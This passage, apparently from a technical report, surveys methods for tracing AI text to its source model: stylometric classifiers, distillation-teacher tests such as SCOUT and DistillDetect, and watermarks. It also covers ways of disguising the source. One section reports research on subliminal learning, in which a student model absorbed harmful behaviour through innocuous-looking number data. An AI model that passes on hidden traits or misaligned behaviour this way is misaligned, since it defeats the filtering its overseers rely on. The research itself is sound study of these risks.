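The classifier uses logistic regression, a simple method that gives each measurement a weight for each model, adds up the weighted measurements and picks the model with the highest total. The team trained it on the answers to four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating the prompts until each had been used for testing.

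### Removing the habits in layers

Each step works on the result of the one before. The first cuts words from the beginning and end of the answer, 15 from each side if the answer has more than 50 words. The second removes headings, bullets, bold type and other formatting. The third deletes punctuation, symbols and emojis and changes capitals to lower case. For example, if an answer contains the bulleted line "Water the fern first; dry roots break easily!" with the first word in bold, the second step removes the bullet and the bold type, and the third leaves "water the fern first dry roots break easily".

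For the paraphrase, GPT-4o-mini thoroughly rewrote each answer, with instructions to keep every fact, name, number and example. It might turn the same line into "Moisten the plant beforehand, because parched roots snap." Finally, the team applied all three removals to the paraphrased answers.

| Version of the answer | Structure | Grammar | Word choice | Meaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
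| Raw text | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Openings and endings removed | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed too | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Punctuation and capitals removed too | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase only | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase and all removals | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

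The three removals together lower the score by 14 points, and the paraphrase alone lowers it by 10. Combining the removals with the paraphrase lowers it by 26, about the sum of the separate drops, so they mostly destroy different clues.

Word choice is the best single kind of evidence in every row. On text that has lost its surface features but kept its wording, it does slightly better alone than combined with the other kinds. More surprisingly, it still helps identify the model after a full paraphrase, probably because the paraphraser had to keep the original's facts and examples. If a model habitually uses the same few examples, they will still appear in the rewritten text, along with many of the same words.

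Structure is the most fragile. The removals halve its accuracy, but the paraphrase barely lowers it, because the paraphraser was also told to keep the length and broad organization. The "meaning" label is a little misleading, because the embedding must also reflect style. Deleting punctuation hardly changes what a text means, yet it lowered accuracy from 56% to 51%.

### Rewriting that the classifier hasn't met

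The team recalculated the measurements for each altered version and apparently trained a new classifier on each. Investigators usually don't know how someone has altered a text, so they can't train a classifier for that change. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, measured the difference this makes. Seven models wrote passages about financial risk, and another model rewrote them in four ways. The table shows how often a classifier that uses short strings of characters identified the right model. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

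| Rewriting | Trained on original passages only | Trained on this rewriting too | Trained on the other three rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to another language and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Imitation of the style of company filings | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Request to make the source hard to identify | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The rewritten passages still contained the fingerprint, since a classifier with the right training could use it. The classifier trained on originals had learned to rely on features that the rewriting changed. A fall in accuracy after paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that the paraphrase destroyed the fingerprint. The high figures in the last two columns are a best case, because all the passages cover one narrow subject and all four rewritings are similar.

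Other classifiers trained only on the originals did worse on the imitation of company filings. One based on whole words fell from 98.7% to 29.0%, and a neural network fell from 96.0% to 9.4%, which is worse than guessing.

Armstrong let a classifier decline to name a source when more than one seemed plausible, or none did. This helped on paraphrased passages, where the classifier nearly always declined and named a wrong source only 0.3% of the time. But on the imitations of company filings, it named a single source for 55% of passages, and about three quarters of those names were wrong. An investigator who saw only the classifier's answer would have no warning that the style had changed.

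### Closely related models

The eight models in the main test came from different companies or at least different product lines. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* also compared related models in pairs, where a random guess is right half the time. The figures use all four kinds of evidence.

| Pair | Raw text | After paraphrase and all removals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 55% |
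| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B | 75% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 63% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 83% |

Two sizes of the same Llama release are harder to tell apart than two generations of Llama. Results for other families varied a lot. The classifier separated GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.1-mini 79% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 83% of the time.

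One answer is weak evidence of which size of Llama 3.1 wrote it, but a batch of answers can be much stronger evidence. If an investigator had 51 answers from the same source, and the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote at 61% accuracy per answer would be right about 95% of the time. After the answers were paraphrased and their visible habits removed, reaching 95% would take about 300 answers. As with clips from one video call, the errors won't be fully independent, so the investigator would need more answers than these estimates.

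The teacher and student results show that a distilled model writes differently from its teacher, but they aren't evidence that it learned from that teacher, because the classifier can also separate unrelated models. If anything, a student that had closely copied its teacher's habits would be hard to tell apart from it. To find evidence of descent, an investigator would need a different test that compares the student with several possible teachers.

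The 99.6% for the Mistral pair may also have a simple explanation. Once formatting and punctuation are removed, the structural measurements capture little except an answer's length and repeated phrases, yet they alone still separated this pair 98% of the time. One of the two models probably wrote much longer or more repetitive answers. Repetition is the likelier cause, because paraphrasing kept the length roughly the same but cut the figure for structure to 73%. An investigator could notice a difference like that without a classifier.

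For the finest-grained comparison, the team trained small add-ons to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems. They used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged, and applied each add-on at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. Averaged over all the strengths, word choice separated the adapted Llama from the original 60% of the time, but separated neighboring strengths only 52% of the time. For Qwen the figures were 70% and 57%. So the text can suggest that someone has modified a known model, but it gives little indication of which of two similar modifications they used.

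### Short texts, new tasks and other languages

Shorter texts are harder to trace to a model. The team took answers of at least 400 words, applied the paraphrase and all the removals, and gave the classifier only part of each. With 50 words from the beginning or middle, it identified the correct model out of eight 22% of the time. With 50 words from the end, it was right 27% of the time, and with the full answer about 50%. At every length short of the full answer, the classifier did best with text from the end. An investigator who can get only an excerpt should therefore prefer the closing paragraphs, although a person disguising a text may rewrite those first.

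The team also trained the classifier on three of the four prompt collections and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy on raw text was 75.5%, about six points lower than when all four collections were in the training. The kind of task mattered far more. On the 200 prompts that the team designed, with all four kinds of evidence, accuracy was:

| Task | Right model named, out of eight |
|---|---|
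| Giving an argument or advice | 95% |
| Creative writing | 88% |
| Explaining a concept | 85% |
| Combining source notes | 39% |
| Rewriting a passage | 36% |

When a model rewrites a passage, the content and order are already set, so the model has few choices left that could reveal its habits. Accuracy also varied widely between models. The classifier recognized Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of its rewritten passages and in all of the texts it wrote by combining notes, but recognized GPT-4.1 in only 12.5% and 15%, with each figure based on 40 answers. Many people use chatbots mainly to polish or summarize, so the method would probably do less well on ordinary documents than on answers to open-ended prompts.

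The team tried a remedy similar to the frame subtraction used for faces. They averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt, then subtracted the average from each answer's embedding. This removes what the answers share because of the task and leaves the differences between the models. The accuracy of the embeddings rose from 30% to 49% on rewriting and from 26% to 53% on combining notes. An investigator could do much the same by asking every candidate model for an answer, but would need to know the prompt.

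The team also translated the prompts into Persian and Chinese and collected new answers. Accuracy on raw text was 86% in Persian and 84% in Chinese, slightly higher than in English. After paraphrase and removals it was 67% in both, well above the 56% for English. But a fingerprint learned in one language transfers badly to another. A classifier trained on English answers was right on 35% of Persian ones, and one trained on Persian was right on only 20% of English ones. These tests left out word choice, the strongest evidence, because the vocabularies don't overlap. The grammar software was also made for English, so a better tool might raise accuracy.

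### When the true model is not on the list

Every test in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* is closed-set, meaning the true source is always one of the candidate models. Suppose an investigator has 100 paraphrased and stripped texts, half of them from models outside the list of eight. A classifier with 56% accuracy would name the right model for about 28 texts and a wrong model for the other 72, including all 50 from outside the list.

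Attribution methods can be set to name no model when their confidence is low, but they still handle unfamiliar models poorly, even with very long texts. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 325 books by ten models, with an average length of 49,000 words. It gave each method a confidence threshold and left one model at a time out of the training. Methods were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong names and missed ones. A method that counts short sequences of text scored 0.96 on books by familiar models and 0.28 on books by the missing one. The best method, which tracks how predictable each successive word is, scored 0.91 and 0.58. The scores for missing models varied widely with the choice of training books, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the drop is large for all the strong ones.

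Identifying text from a new version of a familiar model is a milder case of this problem. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATLAS, which was trained on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama and tested on three later versions. ATLAS uses five adaptations of a single language model, each trained to predict text from one family. It assigns a new text to the family whose adaptation gives the words the highest probabilities, and it limits the influence of any one word so that a few unusual choices can't decide the result.

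ATLAS identified the right model family for 99.7% of texts under familiar conditions and 98.0% when only the kind of writing changed. Accuracy fell to 84.3% on later model versions and to 74.3% when both the version and the kind of writing changed. The best competing method reached 65.3% when both changed. A model's fingerprint seems to change more between versions than between kinds of writing, so an investigator needs recent samples from every candidate.

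A general chatbot can also name the source of a text without any list. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five recent models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories and asked who wrote each one. The five models had no web access and no samples for comparison.

| Model naming the source | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts from eight other labs | Exact model, all texts |
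|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three models are very good at recognizing the largest American laboratories, even from one text, but they are less reliable at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 named the correct model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For the 2026 texts, it usually named an older model from the same laboratory, probably because its training data contained little text from the newer models.

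The results for the other eight laboratories show that a method can act as if it had a closed list of candidates even when no one has supplied one. The top three models attributed nearly every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and K3's texts share some of Claude's traits. But for most of the other open models whose texts they attributed to Claude, they cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, so they were probably falling back on a familiar name. A confident "Claude" from such a model is therefore good evidence if the only suspects are the three big laboratories, but much weaker evidence if a smaller one could be responsible.

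### Human editors and mixed sources

The paraphraser in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* was a model, and the team acknowledges that its changes don't represent the full range of human editing. People who edit a model's text may leave more of its style in place than they think. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to revise a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the texts sounded like them. The revisions moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but the results remained much closer to the model's writing than to what that person wrote alone. Participants nevertheless rated the revised texts as being as true to their own style as the texts they wrote alone. The study measured similarity to one model's drafts, so it doesn't show whether an investigator could have distinguished that model from others.

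Editing by experts seems to weaken the detection of machine writing more than a change of model does, according to earlier work on about 6,500 texts described in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). The paper also reports that attribution gets worse on texts that people and models wrote together.

In other cases, a person writes the text and a model edits it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares human, model-generated and model-edited text on 14 measures of style. The measures separated model-edited text from model-generated text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, but separated it from purely human text much less well, with an AUC of 0.80. The model's editing left the text close to the person's original, which fits the poor results for rewriting tasks. When a document has several contributors, an investigator would want to know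 which passages came from which source, and Ko and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem.

### Writing in another model's style

Asking a model to write like someone else doesn't hide which model wrote the text. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that models imitating particular human writers kept a characteristic style that differed from those of the writers and of other models. Deliberate rewriting is more effective. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers often attribute the rewritten text to whichever other model the rewriter chose, so a matching fingerprint doesn't prove the source. When someone has a motive to frame a competitor, an accusation should also rest on records that a rewriter can't alter, such as the provider's logs.

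## Finding which model taught another, without a planted mark

A relay returns the source model's answers, but a distilled student writes new ones, so its only link to its teacher is its training. That training rewards the student for predicting the teacher's exact words, so the student picks up the teacher's style as well as its knowledge.

A teacher model's style transfers quickly. Rawat and colleagues trained copies of a small model on mathematics answers from three different teachers. After only 32 answers, their detection method could identify the right teacher for each copy.

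### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can also acquire traits with no visible connection to its training text. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and deleted any answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation. After training on the remaining lists, a student named the owl as its favorite animal far more often than before, although it had never been given the instruction.

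In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), the same team reports that the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to more than 60% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student. Harmful behavior also transferred. The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. A student trained on that model's numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. The team had removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, before training the student.

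Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. In the simplest case, the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

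Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap can then be negative.

The experiments mostly fit the theorem. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights, but not between other mismatched models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the open models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports small but statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data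 and architectures.

Even between identical models, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the students mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. Without that prompt in testing, they did so in at most 13%. With a system prompt that named the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 98%. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. They couldn't examine OpenAI's models in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning procedure.

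Subliminal learning matters most to a company that trains new models on the outputs of its own related models, since filtering the text may not remove an unwanted trait. It will rarely help an investigator much, because a rival usually starts from different weights. Tracing a copy across companies therefore depends mainly on habits visible in the text.

### Why the closest match is often the wrong one

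The model whose text most resembles a student's is not reliably its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, the first study of teacher attribution, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the answers of five larger ones. Measures of textual similarity identified the teacher with an average AUC of about 0.52, close to chance. Choosing the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability didn't work either. Google's Gemma, for example, gave low probabilities to film-review summaries written by its own student.

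Grammar worked better. The team replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house collapsed" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. They found the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech and trained a classifier to recognize each teacher by them. This method, PoS Templates, identified the right teacher for about 50% to 70% of the students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. Sequences of actual words did slightly worse on most tasks.

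Rawat and colleagues found a way to make probabilities useful. Their method, DistillDetect, compares the student with an earlier version of the same model, from before the suspected distillation. For each candidate teacher, it measures how much better the student predicts that teacher's answers than the earlier version does. Prediction error is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. In an invented example, the errors are:

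| | Teacher A's answers | Teacher B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Student | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Improvement | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The student's large improvement in predicting A's answers suggests that A is the teacher. The student predicts B's answers better than A's only because B's text is easy to predict.

In a test with 19 students and four candidate teachers, DistillDetect identified the teacher of every student. Using the students' raw probabilities instead failed for every student taught by Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. DistillDetect also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven publicly released models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

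DistillDetect needs a suitable earlier version of the student for comparison. For a student that began as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and learned from GPT-OSS-120B, it was always right when the comparison model had also been trained to follow instructions, but always wrong when that model was a base model without such training. It also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When the team used only R1's final answers, it failed on all the public models. Outsiders would often face this problem because companies such as OpenAI hide the original reasoning of their commercial models.

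### SCOUT

A released model may have gone through several rounds of training since the distillation, and its developer may never have published the earlier versions. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for this case that needs only the text that the student and the candidate teachers produce today.

1. Ask the student and every candidate the same questions, usually 200, and keep the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
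2. Replace the words with parts of speech, keeping punctuation and formatting marks, and count every sequence of three, four or five tags.
3. Average each candidate's counts over all its answers. The result is the candidate's *profile*.
4. Drop the sequences that all the candidates use at similar rates. For each sequence, SCOUT divides the standard deviation of its frequency across the candidates by the mean, and removes the 15% of sequences with the lowest values.
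5. Measure the distance between each of the student's answers and each profile. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts, so it is 0 when they have the same proportions.
6. Measure how far the other candidates' answers usually are from the same profile. Subtract this usual distance from the student's distance, and divide by the spread of the other candidates' distances.
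7. Pick the candidate with the lowest score. If its lead over the runner-up is below a threshold, name nobody.

The profiles reflect recognizable habits. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B tends to write headings such as "## Step 2", Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out articles and subjects, as in "Need third". SCOUT averages over many answers, so it relies on what a model does regularly.

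The sixth step can reverse the result, as in this invented case.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's distance | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Other candidates' usual distance | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Difference | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Spread | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The student is slightly closer to B than to A, but nearly every model is close to B, perhaps because B writes in a very ordinary style. The student is much closer to A than other models are, so A gets the highest score. With a threshold of 0.5, A's lead of 1.8 is enough for SCOUT to name it as the teacher. If A were missing from the list and the best two remaining scores were −0.2 and −0.1, the lead would be only 0.1 and SCOUT would abstain.

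### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released small models distilled from R1, and other groups trained them further and published the results. Jang and colleagues collected twelve of these descendants, which came from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, without any new R1 answers. The other two were also trained on more of R1's output. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1, with ten candidates and four sets of prompts.

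| Method | Mathematics (OMI) | Mathematics (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, version from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, version from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PoS Templates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A chatbot (Solar Pro 4) as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also identified R1 as the teacher of the two distilled parents, but not of the two models DeepSeek had started from. With only five questions, it traced an average of 10.7 descendants on the OMI problems and 11.7 on the Dolly prompts.

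DistillDetect failed with the later checkpoint because that version had already learned R1's behavior, so comparing the two versions reveals only what changed afterward. An investigator who doesn't know when the distillation happened could easily use such a checkpoint and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't distilled from R1.

The perfect score is less conclusive than it looks, because all twelve models had the same teacher and only two parents. The score also depends on how many sequences the filter in the fourth step removes. On the OASST1 prompts, SCOUT traced all twelve models when the filter removed 10% or 15% of the sequences, but only five at 5% and one at 25%. The mathematics results were the same at every setting. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout, but an investigator working with new models and conversational prompts should check whether the answer changes with the setting.

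Answer length doesn't explain SCOUT's results. In a controlled test, matching models by the number of characters in their answers identified all the students of GPT-OSS-120B but none of Qwen-3-8B's, while SCOUT identified both groups. Changing the randomness of the candidates' answers didn't change any verdict.

The team also followed 13 public models, distilled from five teachers, through their published training stages. Every version after distillation was closer to its teacher, relative to the other candidates, than the original model had been. This shows that the signature lasts through further training, but the team knew the teachers in advance, so it doesn't show that SCOUT would have picked the right one each time.

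### When the true teacher is missing

An investigator usually can't be sure that the real teacher is among the candidates. To test this case, Jang and colleagues trained 19 small student models on mathematics answers and 19 on conversations. Each student had one of three teachers, and a fourth model served as a decoy. The team ran every method once with the teacher among the candidates and once without it. A result counted only if the method picked the same model on two sets of prompts. The numbers in the table are out of 19.

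| Method | Mathematics: teacher found | Mathematics: wrong model named after removal | Conversation: teacher found | Conversation: wrong model named after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| PoS Templates | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

SCOUT is clearly the best of the three here. But even with no false accusations in 19 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 15%, which is too uncertain for screening a large number of mostly innocent models. Rawat and colleagues had reported better figures for DistillDetect in their own version of the mathematics test, where it found 13 teachers and made no false accusations.

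These thresholds came from students of the same three teachers. When the thresholds were set without any examples from the teacher under test, DistillDetect named a wrong model for 10 of the 19 mathematics students and 12 of the 19 conversation students. SCOUT still named no wrong models, but its correct decisions in mathematics fell from 74 out of 76 to 58 because it abstained too often. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the methods did worse because the strength of the signal depends much more on the teacher than on the student. In their tests, DistillDetect found the teacher for all the students of two reasoning models but for only one of seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which writes shorter answers without long reasoning.

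There is also no established way to choose the pool of models. Adding a model changes the usual distances, the spread and which sequences are dropped, so a suspect's score can depend on which innocent models the investigator included.

### Tests that use the teacher's logs or probabilities

The owner of a teacher model has logs that outsiders lack. If the owner can tell which accounts belonged to the suspected company, it can find the exact questions and answers that the student may have learned from. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, describe a test for this situation, which they call *distillation inference*.

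The investigator takes the logged questions and trains 50 small models on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. These *shadow models* show how well a copy and an independent model would each predict the teacher's reasoning. For each question, the investigator calculates the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the suspect's result among the copies and its probability among the independent models. The total over all the questions is the suspect's score. The p-value is

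p = (1 + number of independent models that score at least as high) / (number of independent models + 1).

In the experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B and the suspects began as Llama-3.2-3B. Each of the 500 questions was weak evidence on its own, with an AUC of about 0.67, but the total score separated the copies from the independent models perfectly. An AUC of 0.67 means that the average scores of the two groups differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the questions were independent, adding up 500 of them would widen the difference to about 14 standard deviations. Real questions are not fully independent, but a much smaller difference would still separate the groups.

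With 50 independent models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is acceptable for one suspect. An owner testing 20 suspects would need a p-value of 0.0025 to pass the Holm–Bonferroni correction. That requires 399 independent models, which would be expensive to train if the suspect were large. The test also assumes that the suspect's developer trained in the same way as the investigator.

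Another weakness is the choice of independent models, which learned from reference answers rather than another model's reasoning. An innocent developer may well have trained on reasoning from another chatbot, which could resemble the teacher's much more closely than reference answers do. Adding shadow models trained on other chatbots' reasoning would show whether the test can still distinguish models that learned from the teacher from those that didn't.

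Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose DistillTrace, a test for models that take images as well as text. It doesn't need the logs. It runs the student's answers through the suspected teacher and records the probability the teacher assigns to each token. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), averages over the answer, and subtracts the average for answers that unrelated models gave to the same question. Without this subtraction, every model would look like a student on easy questions, because almost all models would give answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. A rank test then checks whether the differences are positive more often, and by larger amounts, than expected by chance.

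DistillTrace was tested on 64 student models built from four teachers, four small models and four datasets. With 200 questions, it had an AUC of 0.85 and caught 33% of the students at a 1% false-positive rate. Existing fingerprinting methods performed close to chance. If one suspect in ten is a copy, about 78% of the models DistillTrace flags would be copies, but if one in a hundred is, only about 25% would be.

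DistillTrace did worse when the suspect's settings changed. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 12% of the students with a new system prompt and 10% with different randomness settings. It also needs questions similar to those used in the distillation. But Huang and colleagues estimate that putting 200 questions to the suspect costs less than a dollar, so an owner could use DistillTrace to decide which suspects deserve the expensive test with shadow models.

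### Relatives in the pool

Output-based methods do badly when the pool of candidates contains close relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on seven public models that had learned from R1. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT traced all seven to R1. When the team tested each model with the other six R1 students added to the pool, SCOUT traced only one to R1. PoS Templates and the two chatbot judges also fell to one out of seven. DistillDetect still identified R1 for six of the seven, provided it had the right earlier version of each suspect.

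SCOUT was presumably choosing one of R1's other students, whose writing resembles R1's. An investigator could treat R1 and its students as one family. A match to that family would still be useful evidence, but it could not establish that R1 itself supplied the training data.

It can also be hard to tell which model copied which when companies' models are related. When Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the top candidates for its teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The shared habits may have come from OpenAI's o1, because their other tests suggest that R1 may have learned from it, and GPT-OSS may have too. Taken alone, the DistillDetect result would suggest that OpenAI had copied Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues treat it as highly uncertain, since the only earlier OpenAI model they could use for comparison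 was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to be reliable.

Release dates can sometimes help identify the teacher. DistillDetect also ranked R1 first for QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team released in March 2025, two months after R1. The comparison model, QwQ-32B-Preview, came out in November 2024, before R1. These dates fit the idea that Qwen's developers used R1's answers between the two QwQ releases, though the answers could have reached QwQ-32B through another model.

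### A second teacher

A developer can train a student model to copy one teacher, then train it further on answers from another. Jang and colleagues tested this with 36 small students, training each on 800 answers from a new teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher for 16 students after 40 answers, for 33 after 120, and for all 36 from 200 onward. Its attribution did not switch for any of the 18 control students, which continued with the same teacher.

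The team then tried to recover the original teacher by removing the new one from the pool. In a separate group of 18 students, SCOUT found the original teacher for all 18 after 20 new answers, but for only six after 1,000, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. PoS Templates and DistillDetect also switched to the new teacher in most cases.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable for any method that sees only the answers. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that two training histories assign to any set of possible answers. If both histories are equally likely, a test can tell them apart correctly at most (1 + V)/2 of the time, which is 60% when V is 0.2. Further training that makes a copy and a model that isn't one answer alike pushes V toward zero. The experiment doesn't show how close to zero V was, so a better method might still recover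 some of what was lost.

Hiding the original teacher this way can make the student less accurate. The students' median accuracy fell by 10.5 points on one mathematics test and 13.6 on another when the new teacher was weaker than the old one, but rose by about 14 points on both when it was stronger. A developer who had copied the best available model would therefore probably lose some of what they had copied. However, these tests used small models and short training runs, and nobody has published a similar test on a model that learned from millions of answers.

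Dream-7B, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right, learned from answers by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single round of training. Its grammar moved closer to that of both, and four later versions by other groups kept both traces. But SCOUT can name at most one teacher. If two teachers had similar influence, the lead of one over the other could be too small for SCOUT to name either.

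### Rewritten answers and public data

A developer can also change the teacher's answers before training on them. Chen and Du tried this on a small scale by training suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. Their test still flagged every suspect at the 5% level, but the suspects' scores fell between those of the copies and the independent models, and they fell further when a different model wrote the paraphrases. Adding shadow models trained on paraphrased text separated the groups cleanly again, so an owner who suspects rewriting should train some shadow models on paraphrases.

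Methods that don't use logs remain largely untested on rewritten answers. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know whether DistillDetect would identify the original model or the rewriter if one model's answers pass through another before training. SCOUT would probably identify the rewriter, since it relies on grammar and a thorough rewrite replaces the original sentences. An investigator might then accuse a company whose model had only edited the answers.

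Special instructions to the teacher can hide its usual style. Rawat and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer in an unusual format and trained four student models on its answers. DistillDetect identified the teacher for only two of them. That rose to three when the team first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers as examples, so that the candidates would write in a similar format.

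Some signatures would be easy to remove. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use an unusually large number of characters outside the standard English set, and student models trained on o1's answers become measurably more likely to predict them. A developer who replaced these characters with ordinary ones before training would probably remove this clue without losing any of the reasoning.

An innocent developer's model can also pick up a teacher's habits from public data, because people post chatbot answers on websites and publish whole datasets of them. The model s1.1-32B, for example, was trained on a dataset of R1's answers, and DistillDetect ranked R1 first among its possible teachers. The result would be the same whether its developers had queried R1 or downloaded the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues add that two candidate teachers trained on the same data may have the same habits, so a student of one could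 look like a student of the other.

Including more candidates doesn't help distinguish direct copying from learning through public data, but a comparison with independent models from the same period might. If many models that nobody suspects have also moved toward the same teacher since their previous versions, public data is a likely explanation. If only the suspect has, direct copying becomes more plausible, although its developer may have downloaded a dataset that others had not. An owner who had planted a watermark in some customers' answers could use it to narrow down where the text came from. A fingerprint doesn't allow this because it is the same in every copy of the teacher's answers.

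## Watermarks that pass from a model to its copies

An owner can get stronger evidence of copying than a student model's writing habits by planting a pattern in its model's text that depends on a secret key. A model that never learned from the marked text should match the true key no better than any other key, so the owner can calculate how often such a model would match it by chance.

### A mark made of word choices

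A text watermark uses the many points in a text where several next words would work about equally well. In one common kind, software combines a secret key with the preceding word or words and uses the result to pick a random half of the model's vocabulary, called the *green list*. Different preceding words give unrelated lists. The model then chooses green words somewhat more often than it otherwise would.

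Suppose a marked model continues "At noon the" with ten words, and the key looks back one word.

| Preceding word | the | ferry | left | the | harbor | and | turned | north | toward | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | ferry | left | the | harbor | and | turned | north | toward | the | islands |
| Green? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Readers without the key see an ordinary sentence. Someone with the key can rebuild each list and find that nine of the ten words are green, where text written without the key would average five. Nine or more would occur by luck about 1% of the time, so this is weak evidence, but 80 or more green words out of 100 would occur by luck less than once in a billion times.

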